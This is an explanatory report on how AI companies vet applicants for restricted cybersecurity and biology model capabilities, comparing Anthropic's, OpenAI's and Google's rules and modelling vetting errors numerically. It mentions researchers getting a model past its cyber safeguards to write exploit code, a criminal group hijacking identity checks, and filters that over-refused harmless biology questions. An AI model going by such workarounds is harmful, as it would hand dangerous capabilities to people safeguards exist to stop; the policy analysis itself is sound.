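# Inconsistent vetting standards across competing AI developers

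## How AI companies came to decide who may use restricted capabilities

Some artificial intelligence (AI) companies let only approved customers use restricted capabilities, the most dangerous things their models can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. Before granting access, the developer vets applicants by checking who they are and whether their stated purpose is legitimate. Each company writes its own access rules, which set the criteria, checks and conditions for use, so two competitors may reach different decisions about the same applicant. The practice took its present form in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both built up vetting programmes for cybersecurity.

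### The restricted releases of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The company explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user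 complete control of the machine.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. On June 2 the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

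One week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners, saying its safeguards were now robust enough. Both are the same underlying model. On Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests that involve cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests, and the user receives a notice. In early data this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguard sufficient. Anthropic itself decided which capabilities to restrict and which to make generally available, and it could change that decision quickly.

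OpenAI had started earlier and admitted more people. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on February 5, announced a pilot that gave verified users easier access to the cybersecurity capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. On April 14, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

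The US government interrupted the summer's launches. An export-control order took both new Claude models off the market from June 12 to July 1. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that OpenAI, at the government's request, opened GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only around 20 companies, before a public launch set for July 9. Vetting has continued since then. On October 6 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program and moved the Glasswing members into its top tier. The newest model of the class is still open only to vetted users, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

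### Why a company might vet users instead of refusing everyone

Defenders and attackers need much of the same help. A security team trying to repair a flaw and a criminal trying to exploit it must both find it first, and their work up to that point may be identical. OpenAI gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The wording does not show whether the user is a programmer preparing a patch or someone who has copied another company's code and wants a way into its systems.

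Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into the body. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models without being trained for the task. That skill could speed up the development of treatments, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. At launch, Anthropic therefore had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry requests, including those from ordinary researchers, to the weaker model.

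A filter that uses only the request must either block some legitimate requests or allow some harmful ones. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic divides security requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones. Its classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests, along with some that are probably benign, which the company calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In late June it added a classifier to stop one specific way around the safeguards, accepting that this would flag more routine coding and debugging. A wider margin stops more attackers but also turns away more defenders. Vetting can ease this trade-off because it adds information about the person that the request does not contain.

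Refusing everyone access would be simpler, but it would also deny defenders the tool while others build something similar. In February, OpenAI predicted that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

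A model's weights are the trained parameters that determine how it responds. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights and run it without the developer's permission. Users need no approved account, and the developer cannot monitor what they do on their own machines or switch the model off there. As Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them. Vetting therefore works only when users must reach the model through a service that someone controls.

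### From application to appeal

The programmes set different terms, but applicants go through much the same steps, starting with an application from a particular account. For an organisation, both Anthropic and OpenAI want an administrator to apply, and the approval covers the organisation or workspace that applied.

The next step is an identity check. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual presents a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic then examines the purpose, asking applicants to describe their security work and how they intend to use the model. Those who want the more dangerous functions must support their description with evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. OpenAI considers intended use, identity, risk and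 the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

A reviewer can check an applicant's identity by comparing a passport with the applicant's face and a registry. A stated purpose is harder to check because it is a promise about future conduct, which even someone with genuine papers and a real security job can break. An honest applicant may also have trouble proving a purpose, for example when the work is new or confidential.

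Companies grade access, so approval usually unlocks only the functions that fit the approved work. In an OpenAI demonstration, GPT-5.5 under ordinary settings declined to write an exploit for a publicly catalogued vulnerability and instead offered defensive material, such as a tool for checking whether a system runs an affected version. With trusted access turned on, it produced a vulnerable test server, working exploit code and notes on how to fix the problem.

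Monitoring continues after approval, which matters because the purpose check can only predict how a customer will use the model. By default, Anthropic requires customers to let it keep traffic from its Mythos models for 30 days for safety purposes. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), classifiers examine an answer while the model is writing it, a larger model may review the conversation before the user sees any more, and flagged activity can lead to a review of the whole account. Reviewing the whole account is useful because a single conversation about an exploit looks much the same whoever has it, while patterns of use over weeks may differ between users.

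If a company finds misuse, it can limit a user's access, withdraw it, or ban the user from the service. Anthropic reserves the right to reduce or end access to its cyber programme "at any time in our sole discretion" when it sees activity that violates its policies.

Applicants can try to have a refusal changed, though the process for doing so can be minimal. Anthropic lets them apply again after seven days and recommends doing so when their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence. OpenAI refers people who think it has made a mistake to its support staff. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant reported passing the identity check run by Persona, an outside verification firm, and then being told that the identity could not be verified or the account was ineligible. By this account, support staff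 could neither escalate the case nor find out what was wrong. The same person had passed Anthropic's verification immediately. The applicant suspected a software bug, and one complaint can't establish how often this happens, but the case shows how a person can get opposite results from two companies when neither has found anything against them.

### What the law requires of companies choosing users

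US federal law largely leaves AI companies to choose their users. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 sets up a voluntary framework for government review of the most advanced models. Under Section 3(c), quoted in NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing models. An analysis at Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed a licence by order without an existing or new statute to rely on. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6 to the public in July, a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

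How voluntary the arrangement is in practice is disputed. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that outsiders still could not tell which models it covers. Officials also have some part in choosing users. OpenAI told the government who was taking part in its June preview, and Anthropic reviews applications for its highest cyber tier together with the government. There is no published rule stating what standard the officials apply to applicants.

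The clearest case of a binding demand about users was the export-control directive of June 12, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded from this, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that developers need to consider controls to check users' nationality.

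The directive's legal basis is doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export regulations do not easily cover access to a model's answers. The essay also notes that in May 2025 the administration itself rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. The government lifted the controls on June 30. AI companies are bound by the same general laws on sanctions, discrimination and competition as other businesses, but these laws do not specify how to vet a security researcher. Anthropic has asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

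### The safety case and the fairness case

With so little law to rely on, the companies have to defend their choices on the merits, and they offer two justifications.

One purpose of vetting is to keep dangerous help away from people who would misuse it. This works only if the checks distinguish those people from legitimate users reasonably well. A check that makes many wrongful approvals, granting access to people who intend harm, offers little protection. Vetting also improves safety only if the restricted model would give those people something they could not easily get elsewhere.

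The June dispute over Fable 5 showed why this second condition matters. The government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. It reported that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result because it was trying to get its products back on the market. If the result is right, attackers without access to Fable 5 could have used other models for those particular tasks. But Anthropic restricts Mythos because of harder exploits, and the safety case for that restriction depends on how far other available models lag behind.

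The other justification is fairness, which means that people with a legitimate need get access on grounds the company can defend. The typical failure is refusing someone whose purpose is legitimate. OpenAI says it wants to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access, and proposes clear, objective criteria, identity checks and increasing automation. It does not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But a company that sets the criteria and reviews the applications still decides who gets access, even if it applies a consistent rule.

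Anthropic instead based its early selections on how much damage an attack on the applicant's software could do. It estimated that, for most of the partners in the June expansion, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration scarce access, but it favours large organisations over a small hospital or an independent researcher, whose need may be just as real. Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, when it had selected about 200 organisations.

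Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A firm without access may lose customers to a rival that has it, even if the two are equally trustworthy.

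## How the companies' access rules differ

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each give selected customers more help with cybersecurity than the public gets, but they choose those customers differently. Anthropic and OpenAI take applications from individuals as well as organisations, under detailed published terms. Google offers its tools to governments, large institutions and trusted partners. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes are mainly for organisations, so an individual who qualifies for cybersecurity help may have no way to apply for help with biology.

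The rules change often. Anthropic introduced its three current cybersecurity tiers on October 6, 2026, and has since extended them to Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI now calls its cybersecurity programme Daybreak. It last updated its overview of the tiers around November 19, and its guide for organisations, *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, dates from about November 7. OpenAI was using the contract terms attached to its request form by August. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, which explains the document checks, is undated.

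### Cybersecurity

| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the rules | October 6, 2026, with later additions | About November 19, 2026; contract terms in use by August |
| Who may apply | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Adults for the lower tier (Blue), organisations for Blue and Red |
| Identity documents | Passport, driving licence or national identity card, sometimes a live selfie; registration details for organisations | Identity check for individuals; identity and business checks for organisations |
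| Employer or institution | Unnecessary for the lowest tier | Unnecessary for Blue |
| Excluded countries | No list in the programme's rules; the applicant's legal environment counts | Some regions, which the help pages do not name |
| What approval unlocks | Fewer blocks on recent models, including Mythos 5.2, for the work each tier permits | Blue: fewer refusals on some models. Red: fewer refusals on the newest models too, and access to specialised cyber models |
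| Data retention | Compulsory, with exemptions for some organisations | Unchanged by approval; zero retention needs a separate arrangement |
| Monitoring | Automated flags, with human review by default | Automated checks, with possible review of the account |
| Grounds for losing access | Policy violations; serving customers without permission | Cyber abuse; false or outdated application details; weakened account security |
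| Appeal | New application after seven days; separate form for account bans | Another attempt if the system offers one; support staff cannot override the result |
| Users admitted | About 200 organisations in Project Glasswing by June 2026 | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as announced in April 2026 |

Anthropic sets access tiers mainly by the kind of work. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that reported vulnerabilities are real. Red Team Access adds exploit writing and penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, so an individual with Defense Access uses the same model as a specialist attack team but has more requests blocked.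 Anthropic prohibits some activities for everyone, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. A September approval email reproduced in Fintable (2026) also excludes ransomware development.

OpenAI also varies access by model. Under Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer defensive requests, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their ordinary safeguards. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on those two models only for Daybreak Red organisations, which can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. These organisations need further approval to use the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

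Applicants for the higher tiers have to prove more. An established testing firm that wants Red Team Access from Anthropic needs one recognised proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and provide public information about its services and a recent client reference or redacted document. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile usually won't count.

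When an organisation applies to Daybreak, the verification firm Persona emails the contact named on the form and checks the business. OpenAI then judges for itself whether the organisation is eligible and suitable. OpenAI's onboarding guide has no list of qualifying documents comparable to Anthropic's, so Anthropic's applicants can more easily tell what to gather before they apply, though meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

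The companies also treat work for clients differently. Anthropic lets an approved organisation apply to run a managed service, in which the organisation's staff use the model and clients see only reviewed results. Since October it has also accepted applications for some defensive products, if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak users from using it to offer security services and refers them to a separate partner programme. A consultancy could therefore pass both companies' checks and still be unable to use its Daybreak access for client work.

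Customers who buy a model through a cloud company must still go through the developer's vetting. Customers who use Claude on Microsoft's, Google's or Amazon's cloud must link their accounts and apply to Anthropic. OpenAI likewise decides who may use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock.

Google has said much less about admission. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises early access to advanced models for high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the program's members as trusted Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. On July 21, Google DeepMind (2026) reserved a separate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners using CodeMender, its tool for finding and repairing flaws. As of July 23, Google had published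 no selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

Project Glasswing also relied on selection. The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the project's original partners were mostly US companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted that Anthropic would not name the groups it added in June. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access and need no new approval for current models. New applicants for that tier must pass the joint review with the US government and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access.

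OpenAI's April figures, which SecurityBrief US also reported, are for a much larger group, but they refer to the programme's planned size, not the number of people it had admitted.

### Data, removal and appeal

Some organisations buy AI services with zero data retention, where the AI company keeps no copy of their requests or the model's answers. Anthropic normally requires retention for members of its cyber programme, except for organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. VKTR pointed out that retention could matter a lot to buyers in regulated industries, which already face scrutiny over what their suppliers store.

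Anthropic is preparing an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers would store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, and by default their own staff would do any human review. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the two 5.1 models, says the company developed the system with more than 100 customers.

Approval for Daybreak does not change an organisation's existing retention terms. If it wants zero retention, it has to ask OpenAI separately, and a project using GPT-6 Cyber will generally also need a system called Private Safety Processing.

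OpenAI's power to end access is as broad as Anthropic's. The company may suspend a customer without a refund when it thinks this is necessary for safety or for its business. Under its contract, giving a false answer on the application or failing to report that an answer has become outdated is a material breach. The contract also forbids helping sanctioned entities or known malicious hackers. If a third party makes a claim over use that breaks the terms, customers other than some government bodies must cover OpenAI's losses, without the usual limits on their liability. A large bank can absorb that risk more easily than a small testing firm.

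OpenAI may withdraw an individual user's approval for Daybreak, even without any misuse, if the user switches off the required account security or no longer has a qualifying hardware key. To regain it, the user must fix the problem, repeat the identity check and wait for a new decision.

Anthropic offers more ways to challenge a decision. Besides reapplying, approved users can report a wrongly blocked request on one form, and owners of banned accounts can appeal on another. Anthropic promises that its own staff will review these submissions, and the published terms do not mention an independent body.

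OpenAI may offer an individual who fails verification another attempt. If the result stands, its support staff cannot change it or explain the checks behind it. The same limits applied after a technical fault at OpenAI removed some Blue users' access. One of these users reported in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that the repeat check had found them ineligible. OpenAI apologised for the fault but reviewed the new applications under its current requirements.

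### Biology

Both companies make access easier for security researchers than for biologists. Anthropic's public Fable models now answer more basic biology and medical questions than at launch, but they still route professional research queries to weaker models. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 27, confirmed that this applied even to the scientists being offered free subscriptions. A verified principal investigator could add a whole laboratory to the plan, but the laboratory still could not use Fable for drug development.

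Anthropic set up a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government to give approved researchers a Mythos model with safeguards adjusted for professional research, while the protections in other fields remain. When Mythos 5.1 came out, shortly before the October changes to the cyber programme, only a set of US organisations could use it. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic now invites teams whose legitimate work is affected to apply. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't carry over, so a company that tests software and develops vaccines would need to pass two reviews.

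OpenAI offers biologists more routes, all through institutions. The undated form *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's general-purpose models. Applicants must have a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. They must also name someone to watch for insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. An older route, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI.

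For more advanced work, OpenAI offers the specialised GPT-Rosalind models. In *Request access*, it asks for research with a clear public benefit, strict control over who can use the model, and a named person accountable for safety. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, which OpenAI updated around November 1, divides access into two tiers. Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research is for frontier biology. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, although Discovery is the less powerful tier. It doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that the tougher review for Research leaves less for monitoring to catch.

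The companies' geographical limits have also differed. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April for qualified US customers (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*) and by June had opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). A research institute in Brazil could therefore request access to GPT-Rosalind months before Anthropic's biology programme had moved beyond its first US participants. But OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories, which includes free seats, is only for US universities. A Brazilian university would have to apply under a business or enterprise agreement.

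### One researcher, three companies

Suppose a researcher in a middle-income country looks for flaws in open-source software and reports them to its maintainers. She has a valid passport and several published findings, but no employer.

Users can already do a good deal of security work without approval. Anthropic has let the public use Fable to find software vulnerabilities since version 5.1, though it sends requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs to weaker models. OpenAI's ordinary settings allow secure code review and patching.

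If she wants fewer interruptions from Claude, she can apply for Defense Access from a paid account. Anthropic accepts original photo ID from most countries. She would describe her work, and the company aims to answer within two days. Approval would give her Mythos 5.2 under terms that expressly cover independent bug hunting. On the cheapest paid plan, she would pay for it with usage credits. From December 15 she would also need phishing-resistant two-step login.

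In an October version of its rules, Anthropic told organisations that it considers the legal environment in which they operate, the risk that someone might divert the capability, and the risk that someone could compel them to give access. It did not name any countries. If Anthropic applies the same test to individuals, an applicant could be ineligible because of her country even if her passport is enough to prove her identity.

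OpenAI asks her to spend money earlier. She needs an eligible paid plan, at least two secure ways of signing in, and a physical security key of an approved type. A passkey on her phone won't meet the hardware requirement. She can start the identity check only after completing this setup, so she may have bought the key before learning that OpenAI won't approve her. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, and if she lives in one of them, she can't get access whatever her record. *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* describes a user in Saudi Arabia who suspected a regional limit after about ten failed attempts. If that user was right, even living in a supported country may not be enough.

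An applicant who passes OpenAI's vetting gets Daybreak Blue. GPT-6 Sol will then refuse fewer of their requests, but GPT-6.2 Astra will respond to them much as it does to the general public. Google offers them even less, since they would have to count as a trusted partner or Cloud customer, and as of July Google had not said how it decides who qualifies.

The two companies' rules lead to more similar outcomes when a maintainer doubts an individual researcher's finding and she wants to write a working exploit to prove it. Anthropic puts exploit development in Red Team Access and OpenAI puts it in Daybreak Red, and neither company takes individual applications for those tiers. OpenAI says some individuals have access to Daybreak Red as an exception, but she can't apply for one.

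If she registered a company, Anthropic could accept a recent CVE credit in the company's name as the required proof. Without that credit, she would need a second certified tester and would have to wait a year. The company would also have to meet conditions meant for larger employers, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. OpenAI would check the new business through Persona and then decide for itself whether it was suitable for Red.

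If the same woman worked at an established security firm, she could use the stronger tools through her employer's approval. Her skill and intentions would be the same, but the AI company would have an organisation to hold responsible.

### Why the rules diverge

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to disagree about how much access an identity check can justify. Anthropic gives verified individuals its newest restricted model and uses filters to block work their tier doesn't permit. OpenAI keeps the ordinary safeguards on its newest models until an organisation passes the tougher review for Red. The gap may close, since OpenAI says it is working to extend the relaxed settings on Astra to Blue users.

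In biology, release timing affected how strict the rules were. Anthropic started with a very broad block on Fable 5 so that it could release the model while still refining the filter. It explained on August 7, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The later version blocked 85% fewer harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Many early refusals therefore came from a filter that Anthropic knew was too broad, and they are weak evidence of how dangerous the questions were.

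Legal exposure helps explain why Anthropic works so closely with the US government. The export-control order in June made it withdraw two products at short notice, although Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that some members of Project Glasswing could keep using the older Mythos Preview. The order gave the company good reason to agree foreign access with officials beforehand, as it said it was doing for Mythos 5.1. It also developed the biology programme with the government from the start.

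OpenAI and Anthropic are both cautious about government work, but in different ways. OpenAI's additional terms for government users prohibit offensive operations. Anthropic lets government red teams apply, but says it takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they may pass the capability on or use it for something else. A defence contractor could therefore meet one company's conditions and fail the other's.

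Reviewing applicants takes time, which limits how carefully a company can vet each one. Checking a passport and a short description is quick, which probably explains how Anthropic can aim to decide on Defense Access in two days. It aims to decide on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower than that, and it sets no target for Specialized Access. Opening these last two tiers to individuals would add many applicants whose evidence is harder to check than a company's.

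Applicants also bear some of the cost. A hardware key and a monthly subscription are minor expenses for a bank but can be significant for a researcher on a low income. OpenAI offers subsidised use to critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers through its *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, though this does not guarantee access to any model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

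Competition for customers pushes companies towards easier terms. Anthropic presented the changes in Fable 5.1 as a response to complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Users of its coding tool would see around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, partly because the filters were better and partly because Anthropic now allowed searches for vulnerabilities. In June, when Axios reported that Anthropic was planning a more standardised access programme, OpenAI already had one. Anthropic's later tiers look much like OpenAI's. This is consistent with competitive pressure, but Anthropic says its aim is to reach more defenders, and it could have both motives.

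OpenAI says that neither a purchase nor a commercial agreement guarantees Daybreak access. Google more openly considers both trust and commercial ties by inviting trusted Cloud customers, though a hospital that uses another cloud may have just as much to protect.

### Which differences follow from what a model can do

Stricter rules make sense for more dangerous capabilities. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos wrote an exploit for a known vulnerability in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, in 31 minutes. That supports tougher checks for exploit writing than for code review, which both companies have. Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber is justified for the same reason if that model is substantially better at attacks than GPT-5.6 Cyber.

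Outsiders cannot easily tell whether differences in capability justify the differences between the companies' rules. Neither set of cybersecurity rules gives a test score at which a model moves into a stricter tier. To compare Mythos 5.2 for individuals with GPT-6.2 Astra for organisations, an outsider would need to test both models on the same attacks, under the safeguards that approved users get. The safeguards matter because a stronger model with good filters might be safer to offer widely than a weaker one with poor filters.

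Anthropic connects its biology rules to a measured risk. It tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help people create biological or chemical weapons, and concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk level in its safety policy. It therefore kept the same safeguards. This risk is a reason to restrict advanced biology, but not to give US organisations access first, because the model can do the same things in every country. A national limit needs a different justification, such as export law or the difficulty of checking a foreign laboratory.

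Several other differences have little to do with the models. The danger from a stolen account depends on what the thief could do with it, but OpenAI requires a physical security key from individuals on its lower tier, while Anthropic has so far accepted weaker two-step login for access to Mythos. Members of Project Glasswing keep their place in the highest tier without the review that an equally qualified newcomer must pass. Anthropic also limits its cyber programme on Amazon Bedrock to organisations with a data-retention exemption, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that the programme normally requires. As a result, two customers using the same model for the same purpose can get different answers depending on their cloud provider.

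## Who gets through and who is shut out when several companies decide

An applicant whom one company refuses can try the others. This keeps one company's mistake from shutting out legitimate users, but it also gives people who intend harm several chances to be approved by mistake. A simple calculation shows how large the two effects might be and how they change if the companies act together.

Suppose four companies offer equally capable AI models. Each wrongly approves 5% of harmful applicants and wrongly refuses 20% of legitimate ones. Ten harmful people and 10,000 legitimate ones apply to all four companies. These numbers are illustrative.

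### Three ways of deciding

If the companies decide independently, a harmful applicant is shut out only when all four refuse. Each company refuses 95% of harmful applicants, so the chance of four refusals is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. The other 18.5%, about 1.9 people on average, get in somewhere. Legitimate applicants are rarely shut out, because all four companies would have to wrongly refuse the same person. The chance of that is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, which comes to 16 people.

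Now suppose the companies make one shared decision about each applicant, with the same error rates as before. Harmful applicants get only one chance, so 5% of them get in, or 0.5 people on average. But 20% of legitimate applicants, or 2,000 people, are wrongly rejected and can't get access from another company.

Under a shared ban, when one company bans a user, the others refuse that user too. In the harshest version, a refusal by any of the four companies shuts the applicant out of all of them. A harmful applicant would then get through only if all four wrongly approved them, a chance of 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. But only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of legitimate applicants would get all four approvals. The other 59%, or 5,904 people, would lose access everywhere. A milder ban, only for users caught misusing a company's service, would exclude far fewer people.

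| | Harmful applicants who get in somewhere | Chance that at least one of the ten gets in | Legitimate applicants with no access anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 18.5% (1.9 people) | 87% | 0.16% (16 people) |
| One common decision | 5% (0.5 people) | 40% | 20% (2,000 people) |
| Any refusal binds all | Almost none | 0.006% | 59% (5,904 people) |

The chance that at least one harmful person gets in matters most for capabilities that a single user could use to cause a catastrophe. If the companies decide independently, that chance is 87%, even though each company stops 95% of the harmful people who apply to it. If they share one decision, the chance falls by more than half but still isn't small.

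Replacing independent decisions with a common one keeps out about 1.4 more harmful people on average but also excludes 1,984 more legitimate ones, or roughly 1,460 for each additional harmful person kept out. This tradeoff might be worth making for help with a pandemic virus but not for help with ordinary malware, depending also on how serious it is for a legitimate user to be refused by every company.

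A joint reviewer might make fewer mistakes than the companies do separately, since it could combine their evidence. But it would have to cut wrongful refusals from 20% to 0.16% to leave only 16 legitimate people without access.

Companies could also combine separate judgements without letting one refusal exclude an applicant. If approval from any two of the four companies were enough, only 1.4% of harmful applicants would get in, and 2.7% of legitimate ones (272 people) would lose access. Both error rates are lower than with one common decision, because two companies are less likely than one to be wrong about the same person. The rates would be this low only if the companies' mistakes were unrelated, and each company would have to know what the others had decided.

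### The effect of one lenient company

If one of the four companies wrongly approves 30% of harmful applicants while the others stay at 5%, the share approved by at least one company rises from 18.5% to 40%, or four of the ten. This assumes the companies decide independently, so the share is 1 − (0.95³ × 0.7).

The three stricter companies can do little about this. Even if they never wrongly approved anyone again, 30% of harmful applicants would still get in through the lenient company. If the lenient company matched the others at 5%, the total would fall back to 18.5%. The share of harmful applicants who get in therefore can't fall below the least strict company's rate of wrongful approval, however careful its competitors are.

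Inconsistency itself adds little to the danger. These four companies wrongly approve harmful applicants at an average rate of 11.25%. If all four had exactly that rate, 38% of harmful applicants would get in somewhere, almost as many as the 40% under unequal rates. Making the companies' rules identical would therefore achieve little if the common standard were the average of the old ones. The benefit comes from raising the weakest company to the standard of the best.

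A lenient company may also help some legitimate people. If it refused only 5% of them instead of 20%, the number without access anywhere would fall from 16 to 4 out of 10,000. The gain in access is small because most could already use another company's product, but many more people would have a wider choice of products.

The least strict company is the one where harmful people most often obtain the dangerous capability, and outsiders can't identify it just by comparing application forms. A company with a long form may accept false answers, and one that asks for few documents may still do well if it monitors its users closely and blocks the worst requests.

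### Shared mistakes, unequal effort and unequal models

Companies often look at similar evidence, so they make some of the same mistakes. For example, a skilled independent researcher who wants to write exploits is ineligible at both Anthropic and OpenAI for the same reason.

Even a small overlap in the companies' decisions shuts out many more legitimate people. If the four companies always reach the same decision about one applicant in ten and decide independently about the rest, the number of legitimate people without access anywhere rises to 214, from 16 when all decisions are independent. The share of harmful applicants who get in falls only from 18.5% to 17.2%. If the companies always agree about half the applicants, 1,008 legitimate people have no access and 11.8% of harmful applicants get in.

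Some harmful applicants would also deceive every company in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal group that took over other people's genuine identity checks to get into online services. Someone who did this might pass all four reviews. The calculation counts that person once, although they would have access to four companies' tools.

It also assumes that everyone applies to all four companies, which takes time and money. A researcher on a deadline may give up after one refusal, while a criminal group may keep applying. If legitimate users apply to one company and harmful ones to all four, 2,000 legitimate users go without access and 18.5% of harmful applicants still get in. Legitimate users are then no better off than under one common decision, and the public is less protected.

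Burdensome applications don't help much if harmful applicants know which company is lenient. That company wrongly approves 30% of them, so a single application there is about twice as likely to succeed as applying to all three of the others, which gives a 14.3% chance of at least one approval.

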